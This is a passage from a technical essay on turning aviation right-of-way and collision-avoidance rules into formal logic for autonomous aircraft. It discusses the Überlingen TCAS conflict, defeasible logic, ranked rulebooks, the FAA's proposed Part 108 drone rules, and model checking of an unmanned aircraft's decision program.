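The Tupolev's manual was less clear. In one passage, looking out and carrying out the controller's instructions were the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS was an additional instrument. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A table listed climbing after a "climb" RA as a recommendation. If we treat the first two passages as binding, they become:

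□ ( toldToDescend → descend )

□ ( climbRA → ¬descend )

When both conditions hold, no manoeuvre satisfies both formulas. Level flight would comply with the ban on contrary manoeuvres but not with the controller's instruction. A computer would find this conflict immediately if someone had specified that both conditions could hold together. The manual resolved a different conflict by giving the ground proximity alarm priority over TCAS.

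ICAO's documents did not settle whether pilots should follow an RA or a conflicting instruction from the controller. Annex 2 allowed pilots to depart from the right-of-way rules because of an RA, but did not clearly require them to follow it. An attachment to Annex 10, which mainly contains technical specifications, clearly warned against flying opposite to an RA. ICAO's procedures for crews left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". Training guidance from 1997 recommended following the RA over the controller's instruction, but the BFU found that its wording partly contradicted the other documents.

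The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the systemic causes of the accident. It also maintained that TCAS and the controller did not really contradict each other, because an RA takes priority by design. The designers intended this, but pilots had to work from the documents. A FlightGlobal article instead interpreted ICAO's procedures as giving precedence to the controller, with TCAS meant for places where air traffic control is absent or has failed.

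The right-of-way rules added two more answers. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left.

| Source | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO and German right-of-way rules | Keep heading and speed | Give way |
| Russian right-of-way rule | Descend | Climb |
| Controller | Descend | No instruction |
| TCAS | Climb | Descend |

Russia had notified its rule as a national difference from Annex 2. The rule did not apply over Germany, but it was the exact opposite of what TCAS advised. The BFU thought the right-of-way rules had no practical significance here, because at night neither crew could judge the other's flight path well enough by eye. An automated aircraft with good sensors would not have that limitation, so its designers would have to decide what priority to give these rules.

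### How ICAO changed the order

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) attributes its review to the investigation of another case, a near-collision over Japan on 31 January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. There too, a controller's instruction conflicted with an RA, and a crew flew in the opposite direction to the RA.

In a letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO (2002) repeated the 1997 advice to follow the RA. That October, the BFU formally recommended changing the rules, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004), ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003.

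Under the new text, ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), pilots must follow an RA immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) or of approaching ground take precedence over the RA. The order is therefore:

1. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings
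2. Resolution advisories
3. Controllers' instructions

A programmer could use this list almost as it stands, but the text also lets pilots disregard an RA that would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, without defining how large the danger has to be. The amendment also kept the "best judgement" clause, although the BFU considered that the old version gave pilots a freedom incompatible with TCAS.

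The priority also applies only during an RA. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, some pilots ignored a controller's instructions after only a traffic advisory, or after noticing another aircraft on the TCAS display. A program that ranked TCAS above the controller without distinguishing RAs from traffic advisories would make the same mistake.

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, requires a controller to stop trying to change an aircraft's flight path once the pilot reports an RA. Before the report, the controller may unknowingly give an instruction that contradicts TCAS. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after their RA, partly because the radio channel was busy. The BFU therefore recommended developing equipment that sends RAs to controllers automatically. A formal version should use "RA" as the condition in the pilot's rule and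 "RA reported" in the controller's, because a single condition would hide the dangerous interval between the two events.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) exempts unmanned aircraft from the requirement to carry collision avoidance equipment, so an engineer can't assume that a drone will receive a resolution advisory (RA) or coordinate its manoeuvre with an airliner's.

### A small drone that is being overtaken

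American law contains a milder conflict. Section 91.113 requires an aircraft overtaking another to turn right to pass it, but section 107.37 requires a small drone to yield to all other aircraft, including one that is overtaking it.

Suppose a light aeroplane comes up behind a small drone on the same track. The drone must yield under 107.37, and the aeroplane's pilot must give way under 91.113. Proving that two aircraft never both have the right-of-way would not reveal this problem, because here both must give way. Section 107.37 doesn't specify which way the drone should move, so the drone could move right as the aeroplane turns right, into the aeroplane's new path.

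A designer can create a second problem by programming the drone from the wrong document. DO-365, a performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems from the American standards body RTCA, follows 91.113. A drone programmed to follow DO-365 would act as if it had the right-of-way and continue, so it could meet the standard but break the law. RTCA wrote DO-365 for larger unmanned aircraft, which have to follow 91.113, so the designer would be using it outside its scope.

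The conflict can also affect how researchers count violations. ASSURE's *Propose UAS Right-of-Way Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations and Safety* (2024), by a group of American universities, defines a right-of-way violation as one where an aircraft with the right-of-way has to change course to avoid a collision. If a drone changes course to avoid a collision with an overtaking aeroplane, an engineer who takes right-of-way from 91.113 would count a violation by the aeroplane, while one who takes it from 107.37 would count the drone's move as ordinary compliance.

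Two small drones that meet have a similar difficulty. Each must yield to all other aircraft, which includes the other drone, so neither may simply continue. (Proposals for new drone priorities would change some of these answers.)

Lawyers have traditional maxims for such conflicts. A higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. The last maxim settles the drone's duty, since 107.37 is specifically about small drones, but it doesn't cancel the aeroplane pilot's duty to give way. The maxims would have been little help to the Tupolev's crew, whose manual contained both of the conflicting passages. The maxims can also conflict with each other, for example when the more specific rule is the older one.

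### The power to break any rule

The broadest exception in aviation law lets a pilot depart from almost any other rule for safety. Under section 91.3(b) of the American rules, a pilot in command who faces an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action may deviate from any rule of Part 91 to the extent required to meet that emergency. Part 107 gives the remote pilot of a small drone a similar power. ICAO's Annex 2 and the European regulation allow a departure from the rules when it is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", without mentioning an emergency.

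If a rule requires D whenever condition C holds, a direct translation of the American version is:

□ ( C ∧ ¬emergency → D )

Every rule needs the same extra condition, that there is no emergency, but the law doesn't define "emergency" precisely enough for a computer. If the engineer leaves "emergency" as a free true-or-false variable, the model includes flights on which it is always true, and on those flights any behaviour satisfies every rule. If the aircraft's own software sets the variable, it can satisfy every requirement by declaring a permanent emergency, so the design would pass a realisability check.

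A list of emergencies, such as fire, engine failure or a nearly empty battery, would be precise, but it would omit unforeseen emergencies, which are the main reason for giving pilots a general power to deviate from the rules.

The formula also switches off the whole rule, but the law permits only as much deviation as the emergency requires. A drone with a failing battery might have to cross the normal flow of traffic to reach a landing site, but it should still keep away from the aircraft in that traffic. A true-or-false condition can't express this, because "to the extent required" means the pilot should compare the manoeuvres that would deal with the emergency and choose one that departs from the rules no more than necessary.

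Finally, the law permits the pilot to break a rule in an emergency but does not require it, and neither does the formula. An aircraft that obeyed every ordinary rule until it crashed would satisfy the formula. If engineers want the aircraft to break a rule to save lives, they have to write that as a separate requirement.

### Writing the exceptions into each rule

The simplest remedy is to list the exceptions in the rule itself. Section 91.123 does this for clearances from air traffic control. A pilot may not deviate from one without an amended clearance, unless there is an emergency or the deviation is a response to a TCAS RA. ICAO's order of priority can be written in the same way:

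□ ( instructed ∧ ¬RA → comply )

□ ( RA ∧ ¬(stall ∨ windShear ∨ terrain) → followRA )

Any model checker for temporal logic can use these formulas, and a reader can see the exceptions to each rule in one place. But the first formula excuses crews from too many instructions. Suppose the controller tells a crew to turn onto the radio beam that leads to the runway, and TCAS then tells them to climb. The crew can do both, but under the formula they would not have to turn. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, quoted by the BFU, gives almost the same example and allows pilots to satisfy the RA and the clearance together. The engineer should replace "¬RA" with a condition that excuses the crew only from instructions incompatible with the RA, and define "incompatible".

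The list of exceptions can also become long. With n rules, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might conflict, so 30 rules have 435 pairs. When somebody adds a new alarm at the top of the order, an engineer has to check and perhaps edit every rule below it.

Designers can sometimes avoid needing an exception by ensuring that two rules never apply at once. According to the Tupolev's manual, TCAS stops issuing RAs below about 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. Below those heights, an RA can't conflict with a ground-proximity warning, so nobody has to rank the two, but TCAS also gives no instructions about other aircraft.

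### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate from their order of priority. A defeasible rule, written with the arrow ⇒, supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule opposes it. The engineer writes the rules without exceptions and then states which rule is stronger:

r₁: toldToDescend ⇒ ¬climb

r₂: climbRA ⇒ climb

r₃: stallWarning ⇒ ¬climb

r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂

A conclusion holds if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule in its favour. (Facts that can never have exceptions, such as the laws of physics, go into a separate set of strict rules.)

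By 21:34:56, the controller has told the Tupolev's crew to descend and TCAS has told them to climb, so r₁ and r₂ both apply. Since r₂ is stronger, the conclusion is "climb". If there is also a stall warning, r₃ opposes the climb and is stronger than r₂, so the conclusion changes to "don't climb". The added fact removes a conclusion, which can never happen in ordinary logic but is how people usually treat exceptions.

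If the engineer deletes "r₂ > r₁", the logic can't establish either "climb" or "don't climb" from the controller's instruction and the RA. The manual left the crew in roughly the same position. Defeasible logic returns no solution to such a conflict, whereas an answer set program may return two. The missing solution makes the gap easy to detect before a flight, but an aircraft already in the air still has to act.

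An engineer can add a new alarm without changing the old rules by writing one new rule and stating its priority over the rules it can conflict with. The engineer also has to check that the priorities don't form a cycle, such as r₁ above r₂, r₂ above r₃, and r₃ above r₁.

Defeasible logic works well when two definite instructions conflict. It is less useful when every available manoeuvre breaks some rule to some degree, because it determines only which rule prevails and doesn't measure whether an aircraft will miss a required distance by 5 metres or 500.

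### Ranked rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that does measure this, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. If x and y are the outcomes of two manoeuvres, x is at least as good as y when:

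for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule s with s(x) < s(y)

This means that wherever manoeuvre x does worse than manoeuvre y on one rule, it does better on a more important rule. If the rules form a single ranked list, the better manoeuvre is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ. The size of a violation can vary during a manoeuvre, so the score can be its largest value, such as the greatest shortfall from the required distance to another aircraft.

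Suppose a drone can avoid an aeroplane by turning right or left, with these invented scores:

| Rule, most important first | How the violation is measured | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay at least 600 metres from other aircraft | Greatest shortfall | 20 m | 0 m |
| 2. Stay out of closed airspace | Greatest distance inside it | 0 m | 300 m |
| 3. Keep to the planned route | Greatest distance from it | 100 m | 400 m |

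The left turn wins because it does better on rule 1. The comparison stops there, even though the right turn does better on both of the other rules. If the engineer ranked closed airspace first, the right turn would win with the same measurements.

Adding the scores would also favour the right turn, by 120 to 700. But a large enough saving on the route could then compensate for passing dangerously close to another aircraft. A ranking prevents this, but it also lets a 20-metre shortfall outweigh any distance flown inside closed airspace.

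A regulator might reasonably think that the drone should have turned right here. One solution is to ignore shortfalls under 50 metres. The two manoeuvres then tie on rule 1, and the drone turns right under rule 2. This effectively lowers the minimum distance to 550 metres, so the tolerance needs the same justification as the original minimum.

A rulebook also gives a meaning to "to the extent required". If the top rule measures how well a manoeuvre deals with the emergency, the rulebook selects the manoeuvre that scores best on that rule. If several score equally well, it selects the one that least violates the remaining rules, taken in order of importance. Engineers no longer need a switch that turns every rule off, but they still have to define the measure for the top rule. They also need to check separately that an acceptable manoeuvre is available, because the rulebook only compares the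 manoeuvres the aircraft's planner proposes and will select the least bad one even if all of them are unacceptable.

### When two rules have no ranking

Censi and colleagues don't require every pair of rules to have a ranking. Suppose the engineer leaves rules 1 and 2 unranked against each other but ranks both above rule 3. The right turn is better on rule 2 and the left turn is better on rule 1, so neither turn is at least as good as the other. Rule 3 doesn't change this, because it ranks below both of the other rules.

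The software will still choose a manoeuvre. If it keeps the first one it evaluates unless a later one is better, the order of its list will decide whether the aircraft turns left or right. Two drones with the same rulebook could then behave differently, and a software update that only reordered the list could change how an aircraft flies. The Tupolev's crew seem to have resolved the conflict between their unranked instructions in a similar way, by keeping to the one that came first.

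An incomplete ranking can be useful while people are still writing the rules. Censi and colleagues study which later changes preserve the constraints already in a rulebook, and adding a ranking between two unranked rules is one of them. If one manoeuvre was already better than another, then for every rule on which it did worse, it did better on a more important one. That remains true after the new ranking, so the addition can settle open comparisons without reversing settled ones. A regulator could therefore publish a partial ranking and let others complete it without overturning its decisions.

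Published work on rulebooks has mainly been about cars, and as of 2026 no certified aircraft is known to use one.

### Who should set the ranking

Any priority that affects other aircraft has to be the same for all of them, so a regulator should set it, and for international flights that means ICAO. At Überlingen, the two operators' manuals set different priorities, and the Boeing's crew died although they had followed theirs correctly. An operator can safely rank the rules that affect only its own flight, such as those on saving fuel and arriving on time. Engineers should supply worked encounters like the one above, because a ranking that sounds sensible can still produce a manoeuvre that no controller would accept.

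The main argument against a fixed order is that it will sometimes be wrong. For example, an RA could send a crew towards an aircraft that has no working transponder and only they can see. American guidance, as quoted by the BFU, allowed pilots to disregard an RA if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could stay clear. ICAO's amended procedures warn that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the RA. The BFU also doubted that a pilot ever has a better basis for the decision than TCAS provides.

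A fixed order of priority that leaves some discretion is a reasonable compromise for human crews, but software can't apply a clause about best judgement unless somebody turns it into further rules. If an autonomous aircraft's sensors detect an aircraft that TCAS has missed, the designer must already have decided whether that detection outranks the resolution advisory, and how certain the detection has to be. The regulator should see that decision before the aircraft flies, because the crew of the other aircraft will be relying on it too.

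## Changing the rules themselves for unmanned aircraft

One American regulation requires a small drone to give way to an overtaking aeroplane, while another requires the aeroplane to give way. An engineer can record this contradiction and design around it, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can remove it. The FAA has funded one set of proposed right-of-way rules for drones and written another itself, but the two sets differ on which aircraft should give way near the ground.

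Both deal with flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the remote pilot can't see the drone. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, says these flights are now approved through a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that limits how far operators can expand.

### How the universities worked

The University of North Dakota, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and the University of Kansas wrote the ASSURE study, which the FAA paid for. It covers small drones, under 55 pounds, that fly below 400 feet. It is advice to the FAA and has no legal force.

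The researchers first listed gaps in the existing right-of-way rules. The rules don't cover flights beyond visual line of sight, swarms of drones, encounters between several drones that manoeuvre differently, or "shielded" flights, which stay close to a building or other obstacle and no higher than its top. They also don't define "well clear" numerically for every kind of operation. Other rules had gaps too. Drones have to transmit Remote ID, a short-range radio signal that identifies them, but nobody has to carry equipment that receives it.

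The researchers then drew up a matrix for each of five situations in section 91.113: distress, converging, head-on, overtaking and landing. In each matrix they combined six kinds of traffic:

- manned aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B Out
- manned aircraft that don't
- single small drones
- several drones in formation
- drones on shielded flights
- drones in reserved airspace

A matrix of six kinds of traffic has 36 combinations, or 21 if order does not matter. The matrix resembles the completeness checks that computer scientists run on tables, but people made it by hand and used it to plan their research. The final recommendations cover far fewer cases. They include no separate rule for landing, although it had its own matrix, and no rule for a manned aircraft overtaking a swarm.

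The researchers then ran simulations, followed by flight tests in North Dakota, Texas and Kansas between February and July 2024. In the simulations, a small drone had to detect another small drone from 1,641 feet away to stay outside a zone extending 100 feet horizontally and 25 feet vertically around the other drone. It had to detect a manned aircraft from about 12,451 feet away, or just over two nautical miles, to stay well clear, which the researchers took to mean 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

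The shorter distance assumes that the remote pilot responds within five seconds. In the flight tests, remote pilots took 3.43 seconds on average at one university and 5.15 at another. The researchers warn that they have too little data to draw conclusions about reaction times. A formal requirement that uses 1,641 feet should also state the five-second assumption.

### The rules they proposed

ASSURE's rules give first priority to protecting human life. The second priority is that whoever can detect the other aircraft must avoid it. Consistency with the existing rules comes next, along with the limits of the surroundings, such as terrain.

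Between two small drones, the rules for head-on, converging and overtaking encounters are nearly the same as in section 91.113. Between a small drone and a manned aircraft, the manned aircraft has the right-of-way in all three situations, except in reserved airspace. This resolves the contradiction over overtaking by giving the aeroplane the right-of-way.

The researchers also suggest that the best manoeuvre for the drone is a descending left turn, because pilots who overtake normally turn right. The drone should descend at 500 feet per minute or more. The Albatross, one of the two drones whose descent rates they report, could not have done this, because it reached a maximum of only about 408 feet per minute.

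Right-of-way is harder to settle when an aircraft is in distress. A drone in distress has the right-of-way over other small drones that can detect and avoid it, and a manned aircraft in distress has the right-of-way over everyone who can see or detect it. The researchers don't clearly state what happens when a drone in distress meets a manned aircraft that isn't. Their order of precedence suggests that the drone should give way, but a drone that has lost control can't do so.

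The right turn is the most debatable recommendation. In one set of simulations, a helicopter flew head-on towards a drone in a rectangular block of reserved airspace. The two aircraft failed to stay well clear in 67% of runs when the drone made the standard right turn, compared with 18% when it flew to the nearest of several safe zones. The researchers still kept the right turn for head-on meetings because it is simple and pilots expect it. They also preferred it to climbing or descending, since a drone below 400 feet has little vertical room to manoeuvre and may report its altitude inaccurately.

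A predictable manoeuvre makes sense when both pilots are watching each other. But the same researchers put the whole burden on the drone because pilots of manned aircraft will probably not see it. A pilot who can't see the drone gains nothing from its predictability. The right turn still helps in the rare cases when the pilot does see it. Whether that justifies the difference between 67% and 18% depends on how rare those cases are, which the study doesn't estimate.

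### Airspace by reservation

In 2022 an FAA advisory committee recommended that manned aircraft give way to small drones below 400 feet. ASSURE's researchers disagreed and proposed separating aircraft that can't detect each other. Under their scheme, a drone operator or a pilot could reserve a block of airspace below 400 feet for a limited time, first come, first served.

If a drone operator makes the reservation, manned aircraft that don't broadcast their position must stay out. If the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft makes it, drones that can't detect such aircraft must stay out. Manned aircraft that broadcast their position may enter in either case. A crop-spraying pilot without a transmitter could therefore reserve the fields they plan to spray and the route between them.

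The scheme contradicts itself in two places. It is meant to let drones without advanced sensors reserve airspace, but according to a later passage "there should be no scenario" in which a drone unable to detect non-broadcasting aircraft may do so. This is probably a slip, since it would abolish half the scheme. The second contradiction is more serious. Under one passage, right-of-way stays unchanged inside a reserved block, but under one of the overtaking recommendations, a non-broadcasting manned aircraft loses it in a block that a drone operator has reserved.

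If a crop sprayer strays into such a block and starts to overtake a drone, the first reading requires the drone to give way and the second does not. An overlap check on a formal version of the rules would find both contradictions. It would not show that the drone can't detect the sprayer and so can't follow the first reading.

### The FAA's proposal as a table

The FAA published its own proposal on 7 August 2025. It would add a Part 108 to the regulations, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight, and amend section 91.113 to match. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment, summarises the right-of-way rule. A Part 108 drone would have the right-of-way over a manned aircraft unless one of four conditions held. As a decision table, with "any" for conditions that make no difference,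 the rule is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manned aircraft is broadcasting its position | yes | any | any | any | no |
| In Class B or C airspace (around busy airports) | any | yes | any | any | no |
| Manned aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | any | any | yes | any | no |
| Over a Category 5 area (the densest of five population categories) | any | any | any | yes | no |
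| Who gives way | drone | drone | drone | drone | manned aircraft |

Broadcasting means using ADS-B Out or another device that the FAA has approved for the purpose.

Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations. Column 5 covers the one with four noes, and columns 1 to 4 cover the other 15, which each have at least one yes. Columns 1 to 4 often overlap, for instance when a broadcasting aircraft is landing in Class B airspace, but they all give the same answer. The table is therefore complete and consistent and needs no default.

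The FAA's summary is also simpler than the proposal. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* reports a fifth condition that the summary omits: on shielded flights, the duty of drones to yield to broadcasting aircraft is reversed. This condition doubles the number of combinations to 32. Drones have priority in 3 of them if shielding cancels only the duty in column 1, and in 17 if it cancels every duty to yield. Anyone who formalises the rule has to work from the text of the regulation, because a table built from the summary would pass both checks and still be wrong about shielded flights such as power-line inspections.

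The conditions also need to be more precise. The FAA's notice refers to aircraft "taking off or landing", while AVweb describes the same exception as covering aircraft arriving or departing. An aircraft five miles out and descending towards a runway is arriving but not yet landing. The summary also doesn't specify which aircraft has to be in Class B airspace or over the Category 5 area. If the drone is just outside the boundary and the aeroplane just inside, a programmer must guess whether the condition is met. The North Atlantic document had the same kind of ambiguity about two routes and one block of airspace.

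### Whether each party can tell which column applies

A complete and consistent table is of little use if the people and machines that have to follow it can't tell which column applies. Under the ordinary rule for converging aircraft, a pilot who knows that two aircraft are converging needs only two more facts, both visible from the cockpit. The proposed rule requires four, some of which nobody can see.

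Class B and C airspace causes the least trouble, since pilots already need to know when they are about to enter it and a drone can carry a map. Population is harder to handle because the FAA proposes to define Category 5 as anywhere within half a mile of a cell with at least 2,500 people on the LandScan USA population map. Drone software can store that map, but a pilot can't tell where the boundary runs by looking down at a town.

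A pilot knows whether their own aircraft is taking off or landing, but a drone must first detect the aircraft and then infer this from the aircraft's movements.

Broadcasting causes the worst problem of the four conditions, although it looks the simplest. Suppose a light aeroplane is flying at 300 feet over farmland, and its transmitter has failed without the pilot noticing. The pilot believes that column 1 applies and that any drone will give way. A drone ahead receives no signal and continues, as column 5 entitles it to. The table assigns the duty to give way to exactly one aircraft, as it should, but that aircraft's pilot doesn't know about the duty.

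Now suppose the transmitter is working but a hill blocks the signal. Column 1 applies and the drone must give way, but it has not detected the aeroplane. Neither party can tell the two cases apart, although the law treats them differently.

A formal version would need three propositions where the table has one: the pilot has switched the transmitter on, the transmitter is sending, and the drone is receiving. The property to check is then about the rule itself. If B means that a party holds something to be true, then for each party:

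□ ( mustGiveWay → B(mustGiveWay) )

The failed transmitter breaks this property for the pilot, and the hill breaks it for the drone.

The FAA evidently recognised the first problem. In January 2026 it asked whether existing devices can alert users when the devices are not working properly, and what drawbacks there would be to requiring a visual or audio warning. With such a warning, the pilot in the first case would know about the duty, but it would not help in the case of the hill.

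### Whether the party that must give way can do so

Even when a duty is known, an aircraft can't fulfill it without detecting the other aircraft. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Comparing that requirement with the right-of-way rule sorts the 16 combinations into four groups.

| Manned aircraft | Combinations | Who gives way | How that party detects the other |
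|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 8 | Drone | By receiving the broadcast |
| Not broadcasting, in Class B or C airspace or over a Category 5 area | 6 | Drone | With sensors that the proposal requires |
| Not broadcasting, taking off or landing anywhere else | 1 | Drone | No required means |
| Not broadcasting, none of the above | 1 | Manned aircraft | By the pilot's eyesight |

In the third group, the drone may lack the sensor it needs to carry out its duty. The proposal partly deals with this by also requiring drones to avoid airports, heliports and seaplane bases, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025). But the EAA reads "airport" as broad enough to include private strips, so a drone would need a complete, up-to-date list of these, including farm runways, to keep this group safe.

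Pilots object to the fourth group. According to the EAA, the drone won't broadcast ADS-B, so it won't appear on a pilot's receiver. Remote ID is not much help either. ASSURE found in simulation that even the longest-range transmitter barely reached far enough to be useful around manned aircraft, and in flight tests the weakest type was ineffective. Pilots would therefore have to spot the drone by eye. The FAA's proposal would require anti-collision lights, but in one case during ASSURE's flight tests, the crew didn't see a small drone until the aircraft had passed each other.

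Suppose a crop sprayer at 120 knots and a drone at 50 knots approach head-on, and the sprayer's pilot first sees the drone 1,000 feet away. They are closing at about 290 feet per second, so the pilot has about three and a half seconds to recognise it, remember that the drone has priority here, and turn.

ASSURE describes a case in which an aeroplane and a helicopter collided in a mountain pass in Alaska, and the authorities charged the aeroplane's pilot with failing to turn right. The judge dismissed the charge in 1999 because the pilot hadn't seen the helicopter until it was too late. If the same reasoning applied to drones, a pilot who hit a drone without seeing it would have broken no rule. The drone's right-of-way would then help little in assigning blame and would not prevent the collision.

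The EAA points out that some aircraft, such as balloons, may be unable to comply even when the pilot sees the drone in time. A balloon can climb or descend but can't steer, so a requirement that it turn out of the way isn't realisable.

### Reasons for and against the proposal

The main argument for the proposal is that requiring drones to always yield may be impractical, because they would have to detect every aircraft, including those that transmit nothing. AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety* quotes the objection that radar and cameras are limited by range, weather and time of day. Commenters also told the FAA that the required technology would be prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its value for safety. The rule could also make some uses of drones routine. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, lists emergency response, infrastructure inspection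 and logistics.

Another assumption is that the fourth group will rarely arise because few manned aircraft fly that low. AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, calls this the "big sky" theory and rejects it as demonstrably inaccurate. The agricultural pilots' association, NAAA, considers the proposal dangerous to low-altitude pilots. Its members work at these heights, so a national average would understate how often they meet drones.

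More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received discussed right-of-way. Some objected that rules that vary by location would confuse everyone. Others wanted the FAA to require all low-flying manned aircraft to carry ADS-B or a cheaper portable device. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost. A smaller group opposed any new equipment for manned aircraft and wanted drones to detect them instead, but the FAA said this group offered no solutions to the practical difficulties.

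Either alternative would be better than the proposal as a formal requirement. If every manned aircraft had to broadcast, column 1 would always apply and drones would always give way, apart from failures and any exception for shielded flights. If every drone had to detect every aircraft, the FAA could delete column 5. Both alternatives would assign the duty to the party able to carry it out, which is also second in ASSURE's order of precedence. The choice between them is largely about who pays. A spare transmitter that warns of its own failure seems a smaller burden than radar on every delivery drone, but pilots who gain nothing from the deliveries would have to pay for it.

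ASSURE's researchers similarly regard reserved airspace as an interim measure and recommend ADS-B Out for all manned aircraft in the long term.

### The reopened comments and the final rule

On 6 January 2026 the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations. Most attendees supported some form of electronic broadcasting, but they disagreed about which technology to use, and some preferred requiring drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. On 28 January the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days of comments, limited to a short list of questions about devices. Among other things, it asked whether suitable devices were already on the market, whether the performance standards for ADS-B Out should apply to them, and whether they could keep a user anonymous. It did not ask whether the four conditions were clear.

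The FAA sent its final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's substance was not yet public. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. An AVweb article written before that deadline describes the rule as still under review. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft. The right-of-way provisions may have changed since the proposal, so the table above is not a reliable basis for programming a drone.

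### A smaller change in Britain

In 2026, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends law reforms, favoured a much smaller change. It judged the current Rules of the Air adequate in the short term and recommended that the word "pilot" include a remote pilot.

This kind of amendment is attractive to someone with a formal version of the rules because it leaves the right-of-way cases unchanged, so an earlier proof that two aircraft never both have the right-of-way still holds. Pilots also don't have to know whether another aircraft is transmitting, or how many people live below, to work out who gives way.

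But changing one definition extends every duty that uses the word, including those that assume a person in a cockpit. A remote pilot who has to look out for other traffic needs cameras or other sensors, and the new definition doesn't specify how good they must be. It also doesn't set a distance for "well clear". The change assigns each duty to a person only where there is a remote pilot. If software makes the decisions and nobody is controlling the flight, the rules need a further amendment to establish who, or what, must give way. The judgement that the rules are adequate in the short term is easier to accept for aircraft with a remote pilot than for autonomous ones.

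### Checking a draft before it becomes law

It is unclear whether any regulator has formally checked a draft rule before adopting it. The FAA's January notice describes public comments and listening sessions but mentions no formal analysis. ASSURE's matrices came closest to such a check, but the researchers used them to choose encounters to study and did not later check whether every cell had a single answer.

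Public comment is good at finding some faults, such as the balloon and the private airstrip, which pilots spotted and no program would have found without being told about them. It is less reliable for faults that arise from combinations of conditions, because each commenter mostly examines the cases that affect them. The aircraft without a transmitter that lands at a small strip is one of 16 combinations, and is easiest to find by listing them all.

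A regulator could publish a decision table with each draft rule and specify which aircraft's position or equipment each condition refers to and how each party is supposed to know whether the condition holds. Engineers could then run the overlap and coverage checks in seconds, and pilots could check the table for answers that are wrong in practice. The comment period is the right time to do this because the regulator can still change the draft without amending a law that people have begun to build aircraft to comply with.

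## Checking an autonomous system against the formalised rules

Engineers can use a model checker to check whether a particular system obeys the formal rules. The checker examines a model that contains the system's program and a simplified version of its surroundings. A pass means that no run of the model breaks the formal rule being checked. It doesn't cover anything the engineers left out of the model, so readers need to know what the model contains to judge the result.

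### A program made of beliefs, goals and plans

In an early case from 2011, Webster and colleagues checked the decision-making program of a simulated unmanned aircraft. They first wrote the program as a list of reflexes, such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". The model checker SPIN confirmed in milliseconds that the program obeyed the three rules they had chosen.

They then rewrote the program in Gwendolen, a programming language for agents. A Gwendolen program has three main ingredients:

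- Beliefs are statements that the program has stored, such as its altitude or its destination.
- Goals are things the program is trying to bring about, such as completing the mission.
- Plans are instructions with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. If the trigger occurs and the condition holds, the program carries out the actions.

Webster's group uses these words as metaphors. The style lets an investigator see which belief and which plan led to a decision, but checking one rule took minutes or hours.

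The program normally gave avoiding other aircraft priority over navigation. To test the checker, the researchers introduced a fault by removing that priority. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft then began to turn right to avoid an oncoming aircraft, but turned left to follow its route. The checker found the fault when it tested the head-on rule.

In the later study, Webster and colleagues called the program the Executive. It decides when to taxi, when to request clearance and whether to accept a route, while a separate flight control system works out how to move the controls. The Executive polls seven subsystems in turn, including the radio, the detect-and-avoid sensor, the fuel gauge and the route planner. A message that the aircraft has landed triggers one of its plans. If the aircraft was on approach and the location is its destination, the Executive records the landing and requests the fuel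 level.

### Two ways to model the surroundings

The simpler model contains messages but no positions. Its sensor either reports an approaching aircraft or doesn't, and the checker tries both cases. This is enough to check a rule about how the program responds to a report.

A more realistic model can cover fewer cases. Suppose the engineers add the other aircraft's position and speed, but choose a path on which it never approaches head-on. The sensor then never sends an alert, so the checker never examines the program's response to one. But the engineers can't check a rule about distance unless the model includes distances. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

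### A fuel reading that stayed too long

Most of the properties held when the researchers first checked the Executive, but some failed. One of the failures concerned the program's own record-keeping. Whenever the Executive stores a fuel level, it should eventually delete it:

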